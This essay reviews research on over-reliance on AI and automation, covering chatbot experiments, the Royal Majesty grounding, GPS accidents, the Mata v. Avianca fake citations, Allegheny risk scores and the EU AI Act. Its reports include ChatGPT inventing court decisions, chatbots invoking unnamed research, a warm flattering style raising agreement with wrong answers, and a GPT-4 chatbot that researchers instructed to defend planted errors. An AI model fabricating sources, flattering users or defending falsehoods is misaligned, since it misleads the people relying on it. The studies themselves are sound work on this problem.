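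The study tested this approach with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. The largest effects were a 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance, meaning accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, and a 20% improvement in accuracy; typical effects were smaller. Because the reliance measure counts both kinds of error, this is stronger evidence than a fall in over-reliance alone. Forcing a pause when users' trust was high also reduced over-reliance.

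An assistant in everyday use would have to keep asking people how much they trust it, which is annoying, or infer their trust from their behaviour, which is unreliable because trust and reliance are only loosely connected. A company could also use the same technique to detect when customers are losing trust and show them only supporting explanations.

A deeper limit is that the user's trust determines which explanation appears, whether or not the answer is right. A trusting user reads an argument against the answer even when it is right, and a doubtful user reads an argument for it even when it is wrong. The method helps only if people find arguments for wrong answers weaker than arguments for right ones. That is more likely with a school science question than with advice about an unfamiliar illness, where a lay user may find both equally convincing.

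## Experiments with the public using chatbots for everyday decisions

In most of the trials described so far, researchers chose the question and prepared the recommendation. People who use a chatbot at home write their own questions, decide when to stop asking, and can usually use a search engine as well. A few experiments have recreated some of these conditions in tasks involving shopping, health, trip planning and general knowledge.

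### Choosing a car with a language model

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to choose, from each of five pairs of SUVs, the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Of these, 51 used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose and could do the arithmetic, and the rest used a search engine that returned links. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) report in the published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, that GPT-3.5 was the most advanced OpenAI model open to outside developers when they ran the experiment in spring 2023.

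The first four pairs were routine. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats folded down. This mistake made the SUV with the most cargo space look like the one with the least.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choice, routine pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
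| Right choice, 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The records of participants' questions show that nobody caught the mistake. The 24 people (47%) who chose correctly had received correct figures. Most of those who pasted the instructions into the tool got the wrong cargo space, while people who put the question in their own words often got the right one. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got correct answers throughout. No participant looked up a measurement again after seeing a wrong one, even though they had just compared several other SUVs and the figure was abnormally small. Participants who used the tool rated its reliability as highly as the other group rated the search engine's.

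Whether the faster tool is worth using depends on how often such mistakes occur. Suppose that one question in 20 is as troublesome as the one about the 4Runner and that the two tools are equally good on the rest. Over 100 decisions, someone using the GPT-3.5 tool would save about 180 minutes and make 2.3 more wrong choices. She would be better off only if avoiding a wrong choice was worth less than about 78 minutes of her time, which might be true for a phone case but is very unlikely for a car.

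Later comparisons also favour chatbots on ordinary questions. *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from NIM, a market research institute in Nuremberg, describes an experiment that gave 1,503 Americans either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool for choosing among three smartphones or three theme parks. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises an experiment of this kind by Kaiser and colleagues, in which chatbot users visited fewer other websites but chose no worse. It also describes a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, whose participants did equally well with Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search but felt more successful with the chatbot. An average over many questions can hide a failure like the one with the 4Runner, because the model gets most of the questions right.

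### Red marks on doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether colours could prompt people to double-check what they read. The 120 participants used a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that gave the researchers access to the probability of each word in its output. One group saw measurements in red if their probability was 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements marked in green, and a third saw no colours.

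On the pair that the model was likely to get wrong, 26% of people without colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours. The marks seem to have improved discrimination, and not just made people more cautious. Among people who had put the whole comparison into their first question, the number who asked a useful follow-up was:

| | When the tool was right | When the tool was wrong |
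|---|---|---|
| No colours | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Colours | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Bo and colleagues used the same kind of signal, word probabilities, on law questions and jars of beans, and it did not significantly improve discrimination. Success was easier in the SUV experiment because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every question except the first one about the last pair. Low probabilities therefore tended to coincide with wrong figures, and anyone who asked again got the right figure. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot may repeat its mistake, as ChatGPT did when the doctors asked it about bromide.

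More than 40% of the people who saw colours still chose the wrong SUV. Many of them didn't spend more time on the question even though the number that decided it was marked in red, perhaps because they received a flat $5 whatever they chose.

### Good models, poor results in health

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how hedging in an AI's answers to medical questions affects users. People who read a wrong answer stated without hedging were right only about half as often as participants who had no AI help.

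Bean and colleagues ran a preregistered study of language models as medical assistants for the general public. Participants read ten clinical scenarios, and had to identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people using a leading model did worse on both tasks than the models did alone. They also did no better than people who used their usual sources.

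Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the gap can arise in the interaction, even when the model performs well by itself. This could happen in at least two places. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters when describing her condition. She may then miss the important part of the reply or fail to act on it. A final score doesn't show which step failed, and neither failure would count as over-reliance, since the patient may never have accepted a wrong recommendation.

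In the SUV experiment, a simple example of the first problem, small differences in wording decided whether GPT-3.5 returned the right cargo space. The French pupils in Clerc and colleagues' study also tended to get poor answers when their questions lacked important details. A model's score on a medical test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will err when patients describe their own symptoms. People who use that score to decide whether to check an answer will probably check too little.

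### A chatbot that defends its mistakes

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false information in a chatbot built on GPT-4, a model first released in 2023. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each:

- For the quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a false ranking.
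- For the summary, they condensed a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 altered details.
- For the trip plan, they collected information about Copenhagen. The chatbot supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city.

The researchers told the chatbot to stand by its errors and to justify them if anyone objected.

On the items that counted towards the score, the false rankings were about six places off on average, compared with about five for a random order. The Moon ranking put a box of matches third, when experts put it last, and put 20 litres of water thirteenth instead of second. The desert ranking put two litres of strong liquor first instead of fourteenth. People ranked the items significantly worse with the chatbot's help than on their own.

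Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and used a clustering program to find sequences of these actions that went with keeping more or less of the false information. In the trip task, the people who kept the most false information copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the quiz, heavily reliant people went back to the chatbot for each item, while more independent people read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. In the summary and trip tasks, some of those who kept less false information read the instructions or the article before turning to the chatbot.

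The link between pasting and over-reliance is close to true by definition, because someone who pastes whole paragraphs keeps any errors they contain. It therefore doesn't explain why that person trusted the text. The 15-minute limit may also have encouraged pasting. The early reading is more informative because it comes before the chatbot's answer. One participant who kept little of the false information reported already having "a rough outline in my mind", the kind of independent idea that the pricing experiments suggested could protect people.

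Nine people in the quiz relied heavily on the chatbot. They paused, then typed and rewrote questions to it. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" This person knew that the moon has no air, which is the fact that makes matches useless there. Another participant said they had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me".

These participants were sceptical and tried to check, but only with the system that had made the mistake. Real chatbots don't have instructions to defend a particular falsehood, and some give way too easily when challenged, as Passi and colleagues described. Whether a chatbot stands by its answer or gives way, its reply is weak evidence about who is right. The participants could not use outside sources in the quiz, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done so.

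Some researchers, including Shaw and Nave (2026), use "cognitive surrender" to mean letting an AI take over the monitoring of one's own thinking. The term fits the people who pasted paragraphs unread better than the nine who hesitated, since those nine noticed a problem and argued about it before they gave in. Blanchard and colleagues consider it an open question whether consumers tend to accept unverified answers, and why.

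### Who checks when the links are on the screen

Many chatbots now search the web and show their sources, which should make checking easy. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown beside the chatbot's answer and working links. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards.

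Use of ordinary websites varied mostly by person rather than by question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened them for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet 115 said afterwards that they checked answers selectively. Some may have meant checking with another AI tool, and the extension could have missed pages opened in a different browser, but the gap suggests that many people overestimate how selective they are.

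People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". People checked wrong answers about as often as right ones, with no detectable difference.

Checking also helped less than expected, as people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, the chatbot wrongly named Venezuela, rather than Colombia, as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil. A Wikipedia page also ranks Venezuela above Colombia, so someone who checked it would have found support for the mistake. Yazan and colleagues also cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online about false or misleading news made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate it as true.

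Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers with other AI tools, though their own analysis gives little support for this advice. Participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions for which she used more of them than usual. People who are good at finding answers may simply tend to consult more AI tools. Two AI tools can also make the same mistake.

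Participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot rejected its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers asked about difficulty only after each answer, so some people may have called a question hard because they had already found a page that contradicted the chatbot. The pattern therefore does not necessarily show that participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "large language model", were less likely to accept wrong answers, although they did not check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

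Roughly half of the participants used a chatbot with a warmer style, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly the same size and only just missed significance, so warmth probably increases agreement in general. People with the warm chatbot were not significantly less accurate on the questions it got wrong. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though it gave worse guidance.

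The 199 participants had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and many others left the study at that point. These participants also knew that they were in an experiment about answering questions, and they had a search button in front of them. People with a passing question at home probably check answers less.

### How large the mistakes were

Researchers planted very different kinds of mistakes in these experiments. The table gives examples and what a person would have needed in order to notice each one.

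| Task and model | Chatbot's answer | Right answer | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUVs, GPT-3.5 | Cargo space with seats up | Cargo space with seats down | Figures for the earlier SUVs, or a product page |
| Moon survival, GPT-4 | Matches third of 15 | Matches last | Knowing that fire needs air |
| Desert survival, GPT-4 | Liquor first of 15 | Liquor fourteenth | General knowledge |
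| Article summary, GPT-4 | Sneezing flushes out cells | It flushes out particulates | The article on the screen |
| Trip plan, GPT-4 | Wrong admission prices | Current prices | A web search |
| Quiz, GPT-4.1 | Mosquitoes are the deadliest single man-eating animal | A tigress in Nepal and India | The wording of the question |
| Quiz, GPT-4.1 | A country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000 | 2009 | Legal sources, which conflict |

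The SUV mistake and the false survival rankings were large, because following them meant choosing the wrong vehicle or, in an imagined emergency, dying. A wrong admission price or a confusion between cells and particulates would do little harm. The size of a mistake did not determine how easy it was to see. The altered details about sneezing were small, but anyone could find them by comparing the summary with the article. The mistake in the mosquito answer was even easier to see, since mosquitoes do not eat people and are not a single animal.

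Only the SUV experiments show exactly what people did after receiving one large mistake, and few of them followed up on the wrong figure unless it was marked in colour. People did better in the pricing experiments, where they moved their estimates part of the way from $1.5 million towards a sensible price, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Choosing between two SUVs allows no partial correction, and most people know more about what a home costs than about how many cubic feet a Toyota SUV holds.

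The form of the answer may also matter, because a chatbot can give reasons along with its answer. Someone who sees only a price has to think of reasons for it herself, and she may become suspicious if she can't. Liu and colleagues give an example of the explanations they wanted from GPT-4: "Matches are crucial for survival on the moon due to limited oxygen availability". Matches would be useless there because of the lack of oxygen, but a hurried reader may accept the sentence because it is worded as an explanation.

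A chatbot's prose answer can also hide the step where it went wrong. To compare two SUVs with a search engine, a person finds four measurements and does two divisions. She sees each number separately, often on a page that lists cargo space with the seats up and down. The GPT-3.5 tool could do all of this in one reply and name the winner. The wrong measurement still appeared in the reply, but the user could choose without it, so she had less reason to look at it. A page of search results also shows who published each figure and whether the sources agree.

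Blanchard and colleagues point out that right and wrong answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Good prose may therefore make people accept more answers, right or wrong, as explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text. None of these experiments gave some people the wrong cargo figure alone and others the same figure in a paragraph of explanation, which would be a useful comparison.

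Newer models make many of these mistakes less often. Yazan and colleagues first planned to use questions that two AI systems had both answered badly in an earlier public comparison, but found that current models could answer most of them. They had to write five of their six questions themselves, looking for details that models overlook and facts on which sources disagree. If the mistakes that lay users can easily check disappear first, a larger share of those that remain will be hard for them to check. Six questions can't establish such a trend, and a search summary in 2026 still included the dangerous advice that cancer patients should avoid fat, which a specialist would recognise as wrong at once.

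## Deployed systems: accidents, faulty scores and chat records

Outside experiments, people encounter mistakes that nobody planted, and their own money, work or safety is at stake. The evidence comes from accident reports, news stories, court files and computer logs, which record real decisions but usually leave out something an experimenter would know, such as how often the system was wrong or how many people noticed.

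### The *Royal Majesty*

The standard example of complacency is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About an hour after departure, the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The autopilot could not detect the change and steered by these estimates. The crew did not notice the problem for more than 34 hours (24 in some later accounts), until the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

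The officers had plenty of evidence against the GPS position.

| Evidence | What it indicated | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Letters "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS display | No satellite position | Officers copied the coordinates and overlooked the letters |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation receiver | The ship's true position | The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
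| A radar echo where the first buoy should be | Probably a different buoy, marking a wreck | Glare hid the buoy, and the GPS seemed to confirm the chief officer's guess |
| No sign of the second buoy | The ship was outside the traffic lanes | The second officer told the captain he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track |
| Red lights, then white water ahead | Land and shallows | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports and did nothing |
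| Depth alarm | Too little water under the ship | It was still at its harbour setting of zero metres |

Two of the officers' checks depended on the system they were checking. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart using coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the display. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but once the cable had come loose, both figures came from the same speed and compass readings, so they matched and the alarm did not sound. Users who ask a chatbot whether it is sure are also relying on the system they are checking.

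The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of accurate service had persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source. The map on the radar screen was also detailed and convincing. The autopilot's manual warned that operators with little to do may fail to monitor the system, but the warning evidently didn't prevent this.

### Drivers who followed the device

Unlike ship's officers, who have training and spare instruments, drivers with a navigation device are mostly lay users who detect its errors mainly by looking through the windscreen. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected news reports, published from 2010 onwards, of 158 serious incidents involving navigation devices and map apps. Fifty-two people died in them.

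Just over half of the incidents whose technical cause could be judged from the reports involved missing or wrong details about a road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. Drivers can often see these things, but sometimes only when it is too late to turn round. One woman who drove into a swamp had seen the road but didn't know what the right one looked like. She explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay".

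Other drivers had few visible signs that their route was wrong. One man, told to turn right while driving at night, turned onto a railway line that ran beside the slip road. He drove along it for ten kilometres and jumped out before a train destroyed his car. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route across rural Nevada without knowing that it included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Their navigation device had offered the route as an ordinary option, with no sign that it was dangerous.

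*Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, published by the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes cars and delivery trucks that keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road near Herisau. The road is closed to vehicles, but drivers follow their GPS devices instead of the signs.

The 52 deaths include some that didn't result from following bad directions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents. In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which is dangerous even when the directions are correct.

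In 78% of the incidents where the driver's home area was known, the driver was from elsewhere. Lin and colleagues conclude that non-local drivers are at much greater risk. That follows only if non-local drivers do less than 78% of the driving with navigation devices, and their share may be high because people use these devices most where they don't know the way. The conclusion is plausible, since non-local drivers have less local knowledge to check a route against, but the news reports can't establish it.

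### A lawyer who looked and found nothing

In the third case, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, had looked for the evidence. He used ChatGPT to research *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case about a passenger whose knee was hit by a serving cart. In March 2023, his firm filed a document citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge described what happened in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023).

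Schwartz had about 30 years of litigation experience, but by his own account only in state courts. The case depended on an aviation treaty and federal bankruptcy law, so he was closer to a lay user than his profession suggests. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that he turned to ChatGPT after a legal database proved unhelpful.

He searched for one of the decisions, "Varghese", and could not find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. If he thought invention was impossible, he could only conclude that his search was inadequate. Anyone who knew that chatbots invent citations would have concluded from the failed search that the case was made up.

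Two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers named seven decisions they could not locate. The text that ChatGPT supplied for "Varghese" began as a wrongful death claim, turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish". A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the document without reading any of the decisions because he trusted his colleague of more than 25 years, so his check added nothing, like the hourly plotting on the ship.

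Schwartz's explanation calls for some caution because he gave it while facing punishment. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly by consciously avoiding the truth. He did not determine whether the failed search came before the first filing or only before a later one. By the time the lawyers were defending the citations in court, they had reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to automation bias.

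### Why cases cannot give a rate

Collections of accidents consist almost entirely of mistakes that people missed. The NTSB doesn't investigate when a captain compares two receivers, finds a discrepancy and changes course, and newspapers don't report on drivers who see mud ahead and turn back.

Suppose one map app sends 10,000 drivers a year towards an impassable road, and all but 10 turn back. Another sends 100, and again all but 10 turn back. Drivers catch 99.9% of the first app's mistakes and 90% of the second's, but a newspaper archive would contain about ten stories for each. To work out these rates, a researcher would also need to know how many drivers each app misdirected.

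News coverage is also a source of bias. Lin and colleagues note that reporters may favour fatal accidents, while some deaths go uncounted because no witness survived to mention the device. The first error would overstate the share of accidents that are fatal and the second would understate it, and nobody knows which is larger.

Hindsight also makes missed evidence look clearer than it was. Readers of the NTSB report know that the red lights meant Nantucket, but an officer on watch sees many lights, most of which mean nothing unusual. How much one unexpected light should have worried him depends on how often officers see such lights on voyages that end safely, which accident reports don't record.

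Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, used 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. They had three language models judge whether each incident involved people relying on an AI system without adequate checking, and counted an incident only if all three agreed that it did. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, while their share of all reported incidents did not fall.

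The rising number of over-reliance reports could reflect wider use of AI, more reporting or worse habits. Their share of all reports is less ambiguous, but it depends on what else people report. If reports of fake videos doubled, the share would fall even if users had become no more careful. The labels may also reflect hindsight bias, because a report of harm makes almost any amount of checking look inadequate. Requiring all three models to agree guards against one model's odd judgements, but not against a misreading they share. One of the researchers validated the labels.

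Case reports are still good evidence that something can happen. On the *Royal Majesty*, several trained people missed a failure for more than a day with a working second instrument nearby. Finding out how common this is requires records of the times when people did notice such failures.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced records of that kind. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse need an investigation. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score predicts whether the children will be reported again or removed from their home. When the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to forgo an investigation.

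After some time, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong information, because database queries had sometimes returned zero for items in a family's history that should have had other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Unlike accident investigators, they could examine decisions made with both correct and incorrect scores, whether or not anyone had come to harm.

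Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. They used the scores but resisted many of the wrong ones, which is much closer to appropriate reliance than the behavior of the officers on the *Royal Majesty*.

Workers may have followed wrong scores less often without recognising them as wrong. A worker who ignored the score and relied on her own judgement would show the same pattern if she investigated 60% of high-risk calls and 30% of low-risk ones. She would appear to follow a low score 70% of the time when it was correct, but only 40% of the time when a high-risk call received it by mistake. Real workers did use the scores, so this may explain part of the difference but not all of it. For the child,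 it makes little difference whether the worker spotted an error or reached a better decision without noticing one.

The recalculated score is also only a prediction, and a worker may have good reasons to depart from it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the decision also depends on what the caller says, recent investigations and available resources. Their analysis shows that workers followed wrong scores less often, but not that every departure was right.

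Most of the errors were also small. The displayed score was usually equal or close to the correct one, so the study provides less evidence about large mistakes than its subject suggests. A worker who sees a 12 instead of a 13 has little reason to notice the error, and relying on it does little harm.

The workers had several advantages over a lay user. They had listened to the call and could open the family's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool's calculation used a zero. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarizes the study and credits this access and the workers' experience for their decisions to investigate some calls with low scores. A cancer patient reading a search summary has no such records and has never handled a similar case.

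The ship's officers were trained too, so training alone can't explain the result. The difference may be partly that the call workers had to decide about each family, using the score as one piece of information among many, while the officers mostly watched a system that had already calculated the ship's position. If that is right, people who ask a chatbot for another opinion on a problem they are working through are better protected from its mistakes than people who ask it for the answer.

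The direction of a mistake may also affect whether people accept it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. This difference would not be visible in a single over-reliance rate for both kinds of error.

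### What people type back to a chatbot

Chatbot conversations leave far more records than hotlines do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some pairs came from conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the rest came from ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. The newest conversations date from October 2025.

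A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. The model labelled a reply as "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and as "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. These two categories made up 28.7% of the replies. In the rest, the user continued without expressing doubt.

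That figure is easy to misread in either direction. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and typed nothing more, such as a patient who learns she should avoid fat and closes the browser. People who share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. On the other hand, someone who checks an answer elsewhere, finds it is right and asks her next question counts as accepting it without scrutiny.

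The records don't show which answers were wrong or what people checked outside the chat. A user who challenges three answers in ten may be catching every mistake or disputing correct answers. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people voiced doubt, and we can't convert it into a rate of appropriate reliance.

In the same 368,644 pairs, 31.9% of answers offered users the reassurance of an outside authority, such as research, experts or a report, but only 1.33% included a web address. A reviewer who checked a small sample of the answers flagged as invoking an authority found that only about two thirds did so. Adjusting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share that included a web address.

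The true gap may be smaller than that, because the collections don't preserve everything users saw. Only 0.5% of the records from Perplexity, a search service that normally displays its sources, contain web addresses, so some users probably saw links that are missing from the records. Even so, a phrase such as "studies show" can make an answer more convincing without giving the reader a source to open.

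Users were only slightly more likely to check answers that expressed uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, length and other differences, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for these answers. For example, if 20 people asked for confirmation of a plain answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would do so for a hedged one. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high.

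This looks much weaker than the effect of hedges in the medical trial by Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. In the trial, hedges led people to search the web, which a chat record would not show. Hedges in the real conversations were also not randomly assigned, and chatbots may hedge most on questions where users expect uncertainty and see no point in asking about it.

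Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five suitable exchanges, users questioned the chatbot in more than 70% of their replies. Such conversations were more common when people began with a technical problem (14.0%) or a search for information (12.4%) than with a writing task (5.2%). Technical users may object so often because someone fixing a computer can try the advice and see it fail. If so, users would catch bad software advice more easily than bad medical advice, whose failure may take months to appear.

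The classification is uncertain. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. No one has measured how many checking or challenging replies the model missed, so their true share could be higher.

### Whether field and laboratory agree

Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed recent experiments and concluded that researchers largely neglect to reproduce realistic decisions. If so, the rates in those experiments may not carry over to everyday life. The mechanisms are more likely to carry over, because some of them also appear in the field.

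The officers who read coordinates beside the letters "SOL" and "DR" closely resemble Manzey's participants, who opened the right readings but didn't take them in. Drivers in unfamiliar country resemble the newcomer to a city who can't tell that a rent estimate is absurd. Doubt was concentrated in some conversations, which fits Yazan and colleagues' finding that checking varied more by person than by question, although the chat records don't show which conversations came from the same person.

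Most experiments show a recommendation once and ask for a decision within minutes. On a ship or in a car, people follow a recommendation for longer, and evidence against it builds up along the way. This gives them more chances to catch a mistake, but also more time to become committed to the route. A driver who has followed a worsening road for an hour has a strong reason to hope that it improves.

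Knowing they are being studied probably makes participants more careful than people at home, while low pay and trivial tasks probably make them less careful. Laboratory rates of over-reliance could therefore be higher or lower than the rates in everyday use.

When a company discovers that a system has been giving wrong answers for weeks, it could compare what users did after those answers with what they did after correct ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the scores in the Allegheny study. Such faults are not uncommon, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, but organisations rarely disclose them as openly as Allegheny County did.

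### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to over-rely on the system.

These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

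Article 14 is mainly about people who use AI at work, such as an employee who reviews a hiring system's rankings. It may protect the job applicant indirectly, if the employee catches a mistake. It does little for someone at home who asks a general chatbot about salt or cancer, because it covers only high-risk systems, and a chatbot doesn't become one just because a user asks a risky question. That person has to oversee the chatbot alone, usually without training or a second source.

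Even for employees, awareness is the weakest part of the requirement. Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after learning about automation bias, and the *Royal Majesty* ran aground even though its autopilot came with a written warning. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. That could catch many errors if both examine the images themselves, but very few if the second relies on the first, as LoDuca relied on Schwartz.
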